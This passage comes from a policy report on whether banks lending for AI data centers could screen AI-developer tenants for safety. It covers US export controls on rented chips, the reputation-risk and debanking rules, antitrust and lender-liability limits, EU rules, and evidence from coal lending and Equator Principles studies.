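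The Commerce Department published guidance on this prohibition for financial institutions in October 2024. It recommends that they check customers against export-control lists before taking them on, then review transactions for warning signs, such as a customer that will not identify the end user. A lender that finds a warning sign should resolve it before financing anything more for the same parties. The department also recommends screening cross-border payments against certain lists, but it does not expect lenders to investigate every payment as it happens. The guidance is voluntary, but a bank that ignored it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know of a violation.

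The prohibition probably did not affect Citi and JPMorgan when they first lent to Bridge, because the Megaspeed investigation was not yet public. Now that Megaspeed is on the Entity List, a lender asked to pay for Megaspeed's new chips would need to see a license first. A drawstop tied to licenses is useful because it lets the lender withhold funds while it has doubts, without having to prove a violation.

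The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum in the hundreds of thousands of dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If officials treated Aolani's entire $480 million loan as the transaction, the maximum would be $960 million. Willful violations are also crimes.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The new rule extends these controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

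Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same requirement applies to later transfers of the chips.

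"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. They would draw about 1 megawatt, while Bridge had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed. Most sites a bank would finance for a Chinese AI company would far exceed the threshold. Chips spread over several buildings still count together if the operator networks them to work as one.

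A change of customer can create a license requirement after the chips are installed. If an American tenant leaves and a cloud company with a large Chinese customer takes over the machines, the transfer may need a license even though the original shipment was lawful. A lender that checked only at signing would miss this, so lenders have a legal reason to ask for notice of new subtenants.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but it excludes many transactions with US-headquartered companies, subject to reporting. The requirements for two identical buildings in Malaysia can therefore differ depending on who owns the company receiving the chips.

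PaleBlueDot's planned site in South Korea is outside those five countries, but the test for Chinese customers applies there too. Even at $100,000 a chip, $600 million would buy 6,000 chips, several times the threshold. The expected customer is a social media platform, so whether the site needs a license could still depend on an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses posts or videos for users.

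Data centers that already served such companies when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Some of the rule's statements about the legality of older arrangements are contestable, according to Morrison Foerster. Lenders may therefore have questions about loans they have already paid out.

The rule also formally removes the January 2025 export classification for AI model weights. Export law now gives lenders a strong reason to ask who rents the chips, but much less reason to ask how well the tenant protects its models.

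### What bank regulators may no longer do

Bank examiners could once have criticized a loan to a reckless AI developer because a scandal might damage the bank's reputation. Two US regulators gave up that power in April 2026: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citibank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks.

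The regulators' rule on reputation risk took effect on 9 June. According to the OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), examiners may not criticize a bank over reputation risk, even informally. They also may not press a bank to drop a customer, or to change the terms it offers, solely because the customer's lawful business is politically disfavored and seems to threaten the bank's reputation.

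The agencies defend the change in the Federal Register (2026), arguing that examiners could not predict how the public would react to a bank's customers. The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help forecast bank failures once it accounted for banks' ordinary ratings. Some commenters replied that lost reputations had brought down several banks in spring 2023. The agencies answered that the public had doubted those banks' finances, which examiners may still address.

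The evidence on bank failures is relevant but narrow, because a bank could lose customers over a loan to a notorious developer without coming close to failing. The agencies' point about prediction is more convincing for AI, since nobody knows how the public would treat a bank that financed the building where a harmful model was trained.

Examiners can still raise credit, market and operational risk, provided they don't use these as a cover for reputation risk. For example, they could ask a bank with loans on five buildings for one AI developer what would happen if the developer lost its business, but they could not tell the bank to avoid the developer for being unpopular. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports standards that also require examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, so examiners may not raise tenant conduct at all unless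 the possible loss is large.

FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) confirms that the rule imposes no obligations on the institutions the agency supervises. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), banks may still consider reputation in their private decisions, as long as a regulator did not improperly pressure them into those decisions.

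The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some state banks, proposed a similar rule in February 2026. Its *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* would bar the Fed from encouraging or compelling banks to "deny or condition" services in this way. Because the rule covers conditions as well as denials, it would also bar the Fed from pressing a bank to add unfavorable terms, such as covenants, to a loan.

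Winthrop's *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk* (2026) gives 27 April as the deadline for comments on the Federal Reserve's proposal and predicts a final text close to the OCC and FDIC rule. In June, the agencies jointly removed further references to reputation risk from shared documents, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk* (2026). Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, backed the FIRM Act in written testimony for a House hearing on 1 December. The bill would make the change permanent by statute, according to EconoTimes' *Gould Asks Congress to Consider Three Changes to U.S. Bank Oversight*. The testimony says each agency has "moved to prohibit" the use of reputation risk, which for the Fed could mean either a proposal or a finished rule.

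### Pressure to serve lawful customers

The August 2025 executive order behind these rules, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, also covers banks' own decisions. It condemns refusing customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank disfavors for political reasons. The order's definition of this conduct includes offering worse terms, so lending with extra covenants might still fall within it.

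The order instructs government agencies, so a bank does not violate it by declining an AI developer. But the agencies can still put pressure on the bank. *OCC releases findings on large bank debanking activities*, from the community-bank trade group ICBA, reports that the Small Business Administration told its lenders to stop debanking and report on their compliance. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* notes that the OCC may refer cases to the Attorney General.

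In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) counted a policy as a "restriction" if it required escalated reviews and approvals before a bank served certain industries. A know-your-tenant check that applied only to AI developers would meet that definition even if every developer passed. A lender could reduce the problem by asking all large tenants the same opening questions and deciding which ones need deeper review based on what happens in the building.

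The OCC's final report in October 2026 covered the nine largest banks it supervises. Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), which republishes the agency's announcement, lists restrictions on industries including coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets, but does not mention AI. Gould said the banks' own reforms might not be enough and that the OCC would consider further changes to how it supervises them.

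A bank declined to help a firearms company sell shares to the public because the company's policies on lawful gun sales did not meet the bank's standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026). This is uncomfortably close to tenant screening, since a lender that refused a developer over weak model testing would also be judging how a lawful company conducts its business. Gould also said, "We are not forcing these banks to serve every customer." He wants them to use "objective, risk-based criteria", which leaves room for a conduct check that measures the chance of a loss.

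Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) says that some experts see political motives in the OCC's report and regard reputation risk as very real. A bank can cite their view to help explain why it considers reputation, but this does not protect the bank from an OCC inquiry.

A stricter federal rule is possible. In January 2021 the OCC completed a "fair access" rule that would have made the largest banks justify refusals with quantitative, impartial standards, but it never took effect. Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026) lists the priorities Gould gave in November 2026 as capital requirements, anti-money-laundering rules and community lending, but not a new version of the fair access rule.

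### State fair-access laws

Some states directly regulate banks' decisions to refuse customers. Florida's 2023 law forbids financial institutions from refusing service because of any factor that is not a "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based standard", including factors related to the customer's business sector. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2024, aimed at the largest institutions.

A grade of "contradicted" for a developer's safeguards would probably not meet the Florida standard because it is not quantitative. An estimate of expected loss seems more likely to meet it, but a state official could ask where the bank got its probabilities, which would mostly be guesses.

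These laws may have little effect on loans to borrowers elsewhere, and national banks could argue that federal banking law overrides them. Hubbard is in Texas, which passed laws in 2021 against financial companies that boycott the energy or firearms industries, but those laws do not protect AI developers.

### Antitrust limits on a common standard

A bank acting alone may generally choose its customers. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, so ten banks that agreed to refuse one developer would face a serious legal risk. The developer could call the agreement a group boycott and sue for three times its losses.

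Banks that jointly refused to lend to a developer in the name of AI safety could not rely on their good intentions as an antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

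Texas and other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had jointly used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal output. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The case shows lenders that a shared social aim can lead to years of litigation.

Lenders can still share some of the screening work by publishing a common list of questions and using one reviewer, provided each lender decides separately whether to lend. The reviewer should report facts and grades but not recommend which developers to refuse. Lenders to the same project have to agree on that loan's terms, including its interest rate, but they should not extend that agreement to other loans. If all large lenders promised to charge careless developers an extra 0.10 percentage points, it would look like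 price-fixing.

### When a lender takes too much control

A lender can also become liable if it interferes too deeply in a company's management. In *State National Bank of El Paso v. Farah Manufacturing*, lenders had warned a clothing company that they would declare a default if a former chief executive returned, though they had not decided to do so. In 1984, a Texas appeals court upheld most of a nearly $19 million award against them. An empty threat to evict an AI tenant could therefore expose a lender to a lawsuit.

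Environmental law gives lenders clearer protection. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested that a lender could owe cleanup costs merely because it had the power to influence how a borrower handled waste. Congress responded in 1996 by amending the Superfund law, which governs polluted sites. A lender may now monitor the borrower and require it to obey environmental law without becoming liable, unless the lender actually takes part in managing the site.

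Federal law gives lenders no equivalent protection from liability for harm caused by AI models. The risk to an ordinary data-center lender is probably small, because several contracts separate it from the tenant and it has no say over the tenant's models. The risk would grow if the lender demanded the power to approve each model's release. A right to audit is much safer. If a serious failure requires a repair plan, the tenant should write it, and the reviewer should judge only whether it meets the standard in the contract.

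### European rules on lenders

Banks in the European Union must look for some of the problems that US regulators no longer ask about. Since January 2026, EU banking rules have required banks to manage environmental, social and governance risks, including over a horizon of at least ten years, and guidelines from the European Banking Authority explain how. The rules define these risks by their possible financial effect on the bank, so European supervisors, like US ones, ask about losses and do not hold the bank responsible for every harm its customers cause.

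A bank could sensibly treat weak internal control at an AI developer as a governance risk, particularly when that developer's fees repay a 15-year loan, although the guidelines do not set a standard for AI safety. ING and Natixis, two of Zankore's lenders, are EU banks and already need procedures for this kind of risk. If a US bank created a special procedure for the same purpose, the OCC might describe it as a restriction.

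The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their business relationships. For banks, this duty covers their own operations, subsidiaries and suppliers, but not the customers they lend to. The directive therefore does not require a bank to examine an AI developer whose data center it finances.

The 2026 revision further narrowed the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in revenue, which do not have to comply until July 2029. The revision also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, leaving victims to rely on national law. An EU bank that wanted to screen tenants for safety would find more support in banking supervision than in the directive.

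### A bank that declines a lawful developer

Suppose a national bank is invited to fund a tenth of the hypothetical $8 billion loan. The tenant is a US developer with no sanctions or licensing problem. Its safeguards have failed twice in a year, and it has refused to give an outside reviewer a repair plan. The bank turns down the loan for that reason.

No federal rule described here requires the bank to lend. The April rule restricts only examiners, and no examiner has pressed the bank. The bank could argue that it has not refused the developer anything, because the formal applicant is the project company. That argument is weak, since everyone would know that the tenant was the reason for the refusal.

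The developer's best argument is that the bank's financial explanation is too weak to be its real reason. On the earlier assumptions, with the stronger backstop, the bank's expected first-year loss on its $800 million share is $120,000, while at 6.5% the share would earn $52 million of interest that year, before the bank's own costs. The developer could reasonably say that nobody gives up that much interest to avoid an expected loss of $120,000, and that the bank's real motive is dislike of how the developer builds AI. The developer broke no law, people disagree about how much caution AI needs, and the firearms example suggests that the OCC might side with the developer.

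The bank can reply that it judged one company's record rather than an industry, and would have lent to a competitor that had fixed its failures. A company's refusal to supply a repair plan is an ordinary reason for a lender to decline a loan. The expected loss on the bank's share would be $960,000 under the weaker backstop and larger loss considered earlier for a developer that rents many buildings, and a bank that had already lent against several of those buildings could have good reason to stop. Concern about safety audits is also not obviously partisan, since the White House obtained promises from six companies to hire outside auditors.

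The bank has the better legal argument, at least under federal law, because the measures the developer would cite create no general right to a loan. Its position is strongest if it wrote the policy before the developer applied, asks every comparable tenant for the same evidence, and can show how misconduct might interrupt the rent. Its position is much weaker if the backstop is sound and the bank's staff discussed only the harm the developer might do to other people in their internal emails. That motive is lawful, but the bank would have to defend it to a regulator looking for banks that refuse lawful customers out of disapproval.

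## Whether screening would change what tenants do

When a bank declines a careless AI developer, the developer loses nothing if another lender offers the same terms. Screening can change the developer's conduct only if enough lenders take part that the developer struggles to replace the money. The refusal must also make the developer pay more or wait longer for its computing capacity. And safer practice must be cheaper for the developer than borrowing elsewhere.

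### How much AI capacity depends on project debt

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the total to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and to pass the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) predicted this shift from cash to debt in *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, and expected private credit's role to grow rapidly.

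Published figures give a sense of the scale of AI data-center funding, but not a full breakdown of who pays. The bond figures below come from 董.

| Source of money | 2026 figure | Would a screen on project loans reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the five companies | over $800 billion | Mostly not |
| Large technology companies' investment-grade bonds | almost $160 billion by October | No |
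| High-yield bonds related to AI | about $55 billion by October | Only if bond buyers screened too |
| Bank loans to projects | no total, but single packages of $15 billion to $38 billion | Yes |

The rows overlap because technology companies spend their bond money on data centers. State funds also contribute, but these figures do not show how much. Abu Dhabi's MGX, for example, was one of the first investors in Stargate, the data-center venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.

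Forecasts give a rough upper limit on what project lenders could influence. Cleary Gottlieb cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028, of which $1.5 trillion (52%) must come from outside the largest companies' cash flow. That share includes company bonds and private credit as well as project loans. JPMorgan expects investment-grade debt to supply more than $2.1 trillion over five years, and high-yield bonds and leveraged loans about $350 billion, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. A reasonable guess is that debt on individual projects, including bonds and private credit, pays for between a fifth and a third of new capacity. Bank loans would be only part of that debt.

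Project lenders mainly have influence over AI developers that rent, since a company such as Alphabet can build without project loans. In July, OpenAI expected to burn through $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to an internal presentation that 高 describes, so it will need outside funding for years. Anthropic's landlords still have to finance most of the space it has leased.

Private credit is the obvious alternative for a borrower that a bank refuses, but private credit funds borrow from banks too. By early 2026, US banks had lent $1.7 trillion to funds and other non-bank lenders, or 12% of all their loans (Leigh, Levin and Talbi 2026, *Bank Lending to Non-Bank Financial Intermediaries*). A bank could in principle require a fund to check tenants before using the bank's money, but this would add another contract between the bank and the tenant.

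*Banking on Nonbanks* (Albuquerque, Cerutti and colleagues, 2026) found that when regulators tightened lending rules, banking groups moved corporate lending from their banks to non-bank companies in the same group. A bank's voluntary safety policy would be even easier to avoid this way, so it would have to cover the whole group.

### What a refusal would cost the tenant

A few refusals would hardly affect a large loan. About 20 banks provided the $18 billion for Oracle's campus in New Mexico, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Equal shares would have been $0.9 billion each. If two banks had refused, the other 18 would have needed to lend $1.0 billion each. If ten had refused, the rest would have needed to lend $1.8 billion each, and some would probably have reached their limits on lending to one company. The developer would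 then have had to pay more, shrink the project or wait.

If refusals raised the interest rate on the hypothetical $8 billion loan from 6.5% to 7%, first-year interest would rise by $40 million. The yearly payment would rise by only about $28 million, because a loan with level payments repays principal more slowly at first when the rate is higher. Over 15 years the borrower would pay about $410 million more. The debt service cover ratio would fall from 1.35 to 1.31, and the project would still be viable.

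The owner bears this cost under a lease already signed at a fixed rent. The tenant is affected only when a developer prices the next lease or when a project fails to get its loan. Even if the owner passed on the full $40 million, it would add only 3.5% to a net rent of $1.15 billion.

Delay would hurt the tenant much more. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for the building and its power supply. At that ratio, a building that cost $8 billion would hold about $16 billion of equipment. If the equipment lasts seven years, the average Cleary Gottlieb gives for AI chips, each idle month wastes about $190 million of it. If it lasts only three years, as some people expect, the loss is about $440 million a month. A tenant that could postpone delivery of its chips would lose less money but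 would still lack the computing power.

The next table compares the $40 million with what some safety measures might cost. The audit and staff costs and the model's revenue are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Cost to the tenant | Cheaper than $40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | $2 million | Yes |
| 50 more security and testing staff at $600,000 each | $30 million a year | Yes |
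| Stopping all work on the campus for 11 days | $69 million | No |
| Releasing a model a month late, at $300 million of revenue a month | $300 million | No |

A tenant could therefore agree to an audit and hire more staff to avoid a half-point penalty. It would not stop a training run or hold back a model for that reason, and those decisions matter most when a model turns out to be dangerous. Avoiding a month's delay would be worth several times as much to the tenant, but a lender can threaten a delay only before it has paid out the loan.

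A tenant would pay the penalty on every campus it rents, but would pay for an audit and a security team only once. A developer that rented five such campuses and was penalized on each would owe $200 million in the first year, more than an 11-day stop at two of them would cost. A moderate policy at many lenders could therefore achieve more than a very strict policy at one bank.

However, a shortage of power rather than capital may be what delays a project. Cleary Gottlieb considers power the main constraint on building data centers. If a campus has to wait a year for electricity, a month spent looking for another lender may not delay the tenant at all. But scarce power could also make screening more effective, because a developer with a connected site and several interested tenants can choose the one that banks will finance most cheaply. A careless tenant could then lose the site even if no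 bank had formally refused to lend.

### What happened when banks limited lending

Banks have tried withholding money from coal companies, and the best study of these policies found large effects. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, identified 82 banks that published limits on coal financing between 2014 and 2021, and matched their policies with the borrowing of 486 coal companies and their subsidiaries. They scored each policy by the share of 14 typical financings it would ban. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 because it ruled out only new coal power plants and certain mines, while Barclays scored 0.93.

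Coal was losing business for other reasons, so simply comparing borrowing before and after the policies would have been misleading. The study instead compared companies by the banks they had used from 2009 to 2013, before any of the policies existed. Some happened to have borrowed from banks that later became strict, and others had not. The companies compared were of similar size and in the same country, so national energy policy could not easily explain the differences.

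*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* found that a company with one standard deviation more exposure to banks with strict exit policies raised 20% less debt a year. After 2015, a power plant whose owner had that much more exposure was 41% more likely to close in a given year. The paper found no detectable switching to banks without such policies, and companies did not make up the shortfall by selling shares. A draft estimated that the policies prevented about one gigaton of emissions, and the published version lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigatons.

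In 2020, the finance chief of Whitehaven, an Australian coal company, described its banking relationships as strong. Three years later, he said it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding."

Coal borrowers changed mainly by shrinking. Plants that stayed open also emitted less, probably because they ran less often. A lender that screens AI tenants hopes instead that the developer will keep operating, but with better safeguards. About 30% of the coal policies considered whether a company had a plan to move away from coal, which is closer to a conduct condition, but the study does not report whether those plans worked.

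A US government program, Operation Choke Point, had much less effect. Starting in 2013, the Justice Department used it to press some banks to drop lawful but controversial businesses such as gun dealers, tobacco sellers and gambling sites. Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Defunding Controversial Industries*, tracked the loans in confidential Federal Reserve records. The targeted banks cut credit to small and medium-sized companies in these industries by 10%, but left large companies' credit unchanged. Most companies that lost credit replaced it at other banks on similar terms. Their investment and profits did not change, and only small companies with heavy debts ended up with somewhat less credit.

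The University of Rochester's *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed* describes data on more than 5,600 affected companies. Billy Xu, one of the researchers, compares the program to turning off one tap in a row of running taps.

Green and Vallee attribute the difference mainly to the number of banks that took part. The banks that adopted coal policies had supplied 60% of the industry's debt, so the companies they refused had few other lenders to turn to. Coal projects also need very large loans, and lenders rely on information that a new bank cannot quickly obtain.

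AI tenants need as much capital as coal companies do, but in other ways they look more like the companies that escaped Operation Choke Point. No lender is known to screen them for safety, let alone lenders with 60% of the market. They are also large, and the coal study found no statistically clear effect on large borrowers. A credit backstop from Google makes it easier to find a new lender, who can rely on Google's credit without knowing the tenant well.

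Banks may also adopt a policy without changing their lending. Several promised to limit loans for mountaintop removal, coal mining that blasts away the tops of mountains. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found that these policies had no meaningful effect on average lending or mining, though larger banks and those under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans. If AI safety policies followed the same pattern, outsiders would need to check what the banks financed.

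### Borrowers whose banks adopted the Equator Principles

Studies of the Equator Principles are more relevant to a conduct check, because member banks set conditions and usually keep the customer. In *The Economic Consequences of Firms’ Commitment to ESG Practices*, Amiram, Gavious and colleagues examined 17,643 corporate loans from 2001 to 2007. Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan adopted the Principles at different times during that period, so the researchers could compare each bank's loans before and after it joined with loans from banks that had not yet joined or never did.

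Borrowers from the adopting banks paid interest margins about 0.45 percentage points lower, a reduction equal to a fifth of the average margin. Their loans were also about 19 percentage points more likely to include an environmental covenant. Borrowers and banks more often renegotiated loans with these covenants or ended them early, which suggests that the banks enforced the terms. In the year after the loan, borrowers scored about 8 points higher on a 100-point rating of their efforts to cut emissions.

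Part of this may reflect which companies chose these banks. When the researchers compared each borrower with itself over time, the margin fell by only 0.20 points, and the result was only weakly significant. They did not apply that test to the emissions rating, so cleaner companies may simply have moved to the adopting banks. The rating also measures commitment and efficiency rather than tons of carbon.

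Power and Tandja-M. (2025), in *The impact of equator principles on project loans*, also found lower margins on project loans themselves, along with more lenders taking part. This is encouraging for a developer worried that a safety review would scare banks away. Compliance in practice may be weaker. The campaign group BankTrack examined eight projects financed under the Equator Principles and found that none fully met the climate requirements. BankTrack chose the projects, so the result does not give a failure rate for all projects financed this way, but independent reviewers had evidently not prevented the gaps in these eight.

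Amiram and colleagues think the lower price reflects lower risk, since a bank that watches for pollution avoids some cleanup costs and lawsuits and shares the savings with the borrower. A similar discount would be hard to offer for good AI conduct. With a strong backstop, the expected first-year loss from misconduct on the hypothetical loan was only 0.015%, so even perfect conduct would not save the bank enough to cover a discount of 0.20 percentage points.

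The Principles' history offers some hope that a new policy could spread. *Self regulation in sustainable finance* (2019) used 18,729 past collaborations between lenders to measure peer pressure. The lenders under the most pressure from partners that had already joined were 33% more likely to adopt the Principles. Banks that finance data centers often lend together, so a few large ones could influence many others. Peer pressure can also lead banks to leave, as the departure of four large US banks in 2024 suggests.

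### The late-2026 credit squeeze

Lenders have become harder to find since the summer of 2026, which might seem to strengthen the position of any bank that wants to set conditions. JPMorgan and MUFG led $38 billion of loans for two campuses that Oracle will lease in Texas and Wisconsin. By mid-October, the banks had been unable for more than six months to sell this debt to other investors, according to SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026). AI writes SnipVote's news summaries, so the six-month figure is less certain than the size of the loans, which 董 also reports.

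The evidence for the New Mexico loan is stronger. In September banks were quoting the $18 billion loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, or about $16 billion in total, and they had to keep more of it than they had planned. S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk in July. A bank that sold a $0.9 billion share at 90 cents would lose $90 million.

More sellers appeared in November. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) describes an unnamed owner offering parts of a dozen data-center loans at once. Sing Tao Daily's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026) reports that ING and Société Générale wanted to sell up to $800 million of such debt, some of it linked to Oracle.

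Bond buyers were also asking for better terms. All four high-yield data-center bonds issued between July and October sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, offered 7.875% interest and still sold its bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. It also had to promise to repay principal in instalments.

The squeeze gives lenders more power because a refused borrower has fewer alternatives, and some projects would become unprofitable if their interest rate rose by another half percentage point. Banks that cannot sell their loans also stay exposed to the tenant for longer, so they have more reason to care about its safeguards.

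So far, though, lenders have used this power to protect themselves against ordinary credit risk. 董 reports that investors are moving toward stronger credit and safer projects. A careless tenant with a Google guarantee would do better in that market than a careful tenant with no guarantor. Banks that need to sell loans also have a reason to avoid unfamiliar conduct clauses, which every buyer would have to study. And a bank that has reached its limit on exposure to Oracle will be glad to lend to almost any other creditworthy tenant.

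No major deal had collapsed by October. Connor Minnaar, a bond investor at Manulife, told The Information that many companies are rushing to bring capacity online and treat the cost of finance as secondary. A tenant in that position would pay the extra half percentage point without changing its conduct, but it might agree to an audit if the alternative were a delay.

The squeeze probably makes lenders choosier about credit but not about conduct. It could still help a bank that already wanted to screen. If that bank had room for only one more loan and had to choose between two tenants with equal credit, it could pick the more careful one at no cost to itself.

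### Whether careful developers would pay more

A screen could easily put the developers it is supposed to favor at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each borrow $8 billion. The careful one spends $32 million a year on the audit and extra staff listed in the earlier table. Its careless rival refuses, borrows from lenders that don't screen, and pays 0.10 percentage points more, or $8 million a year in extra interest. The rival comes out $24 million a year ahead. The careful developer does better only if borrowing from lenders that don't screen costs more than 0.40 points extra. In Operation Choke Point, the difference was close to zero for most companies.

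Developers that rent data centers would also have to answer the questions for one loan after another, while a careless competitor that builds with its own cash would avoid them. An audit takes a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's.

A single shared audit for all of a tenant's buildings would reduce the cost. Across five loans of $8 billion each, the careful developer's $32 million equals 0.08 percentage points of interest, so even a small difference in the interest rate would make compliance worthwhile. A careful developer has also usually paid for much of the work already. If it had hired the security staff anyway, screening would add only the $2 million audit. Lenders to whole companies could ask the same questions before renewing a general credit line, which would extend screening to some of the richer competitors.

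These answers are reasonably convincing for audits and reporting, but much less so for expensive precautions such as delaying a release, where a rival that borrowed elsewhere could take the customers. A lender that demanded such precautions while most others did not would probably weaken the careful developers. It should therefore start with terms that cost a well-run company little, and add more expensive ones only after other lenders have adopted the first set.

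### Private lenders without public authority

The other serious objection is that nobody elected bankers to decide how companies may develop AI. Lawmakers can hold hearings, and companies can challenge a regulator in court, but a refused developer may never learn which employee objected or why. The law article *Do lenders make effective regulators* assesses the Equator Principles as an attempt by lenders to regulate their borrowers' projects.

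Operation Choke Point is a cautionary precedent. In that program, the Justice Department used informal pressure to restrict businesses that no law had banned. It ended the program in 2017, after plaintiffs and members of Congress accused regulators of intimidation.

Supporters of screening can reply that a bank uses its own money and has always been free to turn down a loan. A developer that agrees to an audit in return for $8 billion has entered a contract voluntarily. Choke Point also differed because government officials pressed the banks, largely out of public view. A bank that screens loans could publish its questions, give a refused tenant its reasons and let the tenant respond.

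That reply is strongest when the tenant has real alternatives. But the evidence from coal suggests that refusals change behavior mainly when most lenders take part and borrowers cannot get loans elsewhere. A screen that strong would work much like a license, but without the hearings and appeals that normally come with one. Screening would therefore be harder to defend as an ordinary private choice as it became more effective.

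A lender can reasonably check whether a developer obeys the law, follows its own published framework and keeps the promises it made to the White House, because a legislature or the developer has set those standards and the lender only asks for proof. But a bank that decided for itself that a model was too capable to train would be making a public decision without a public mandate, and would probably make it badly.
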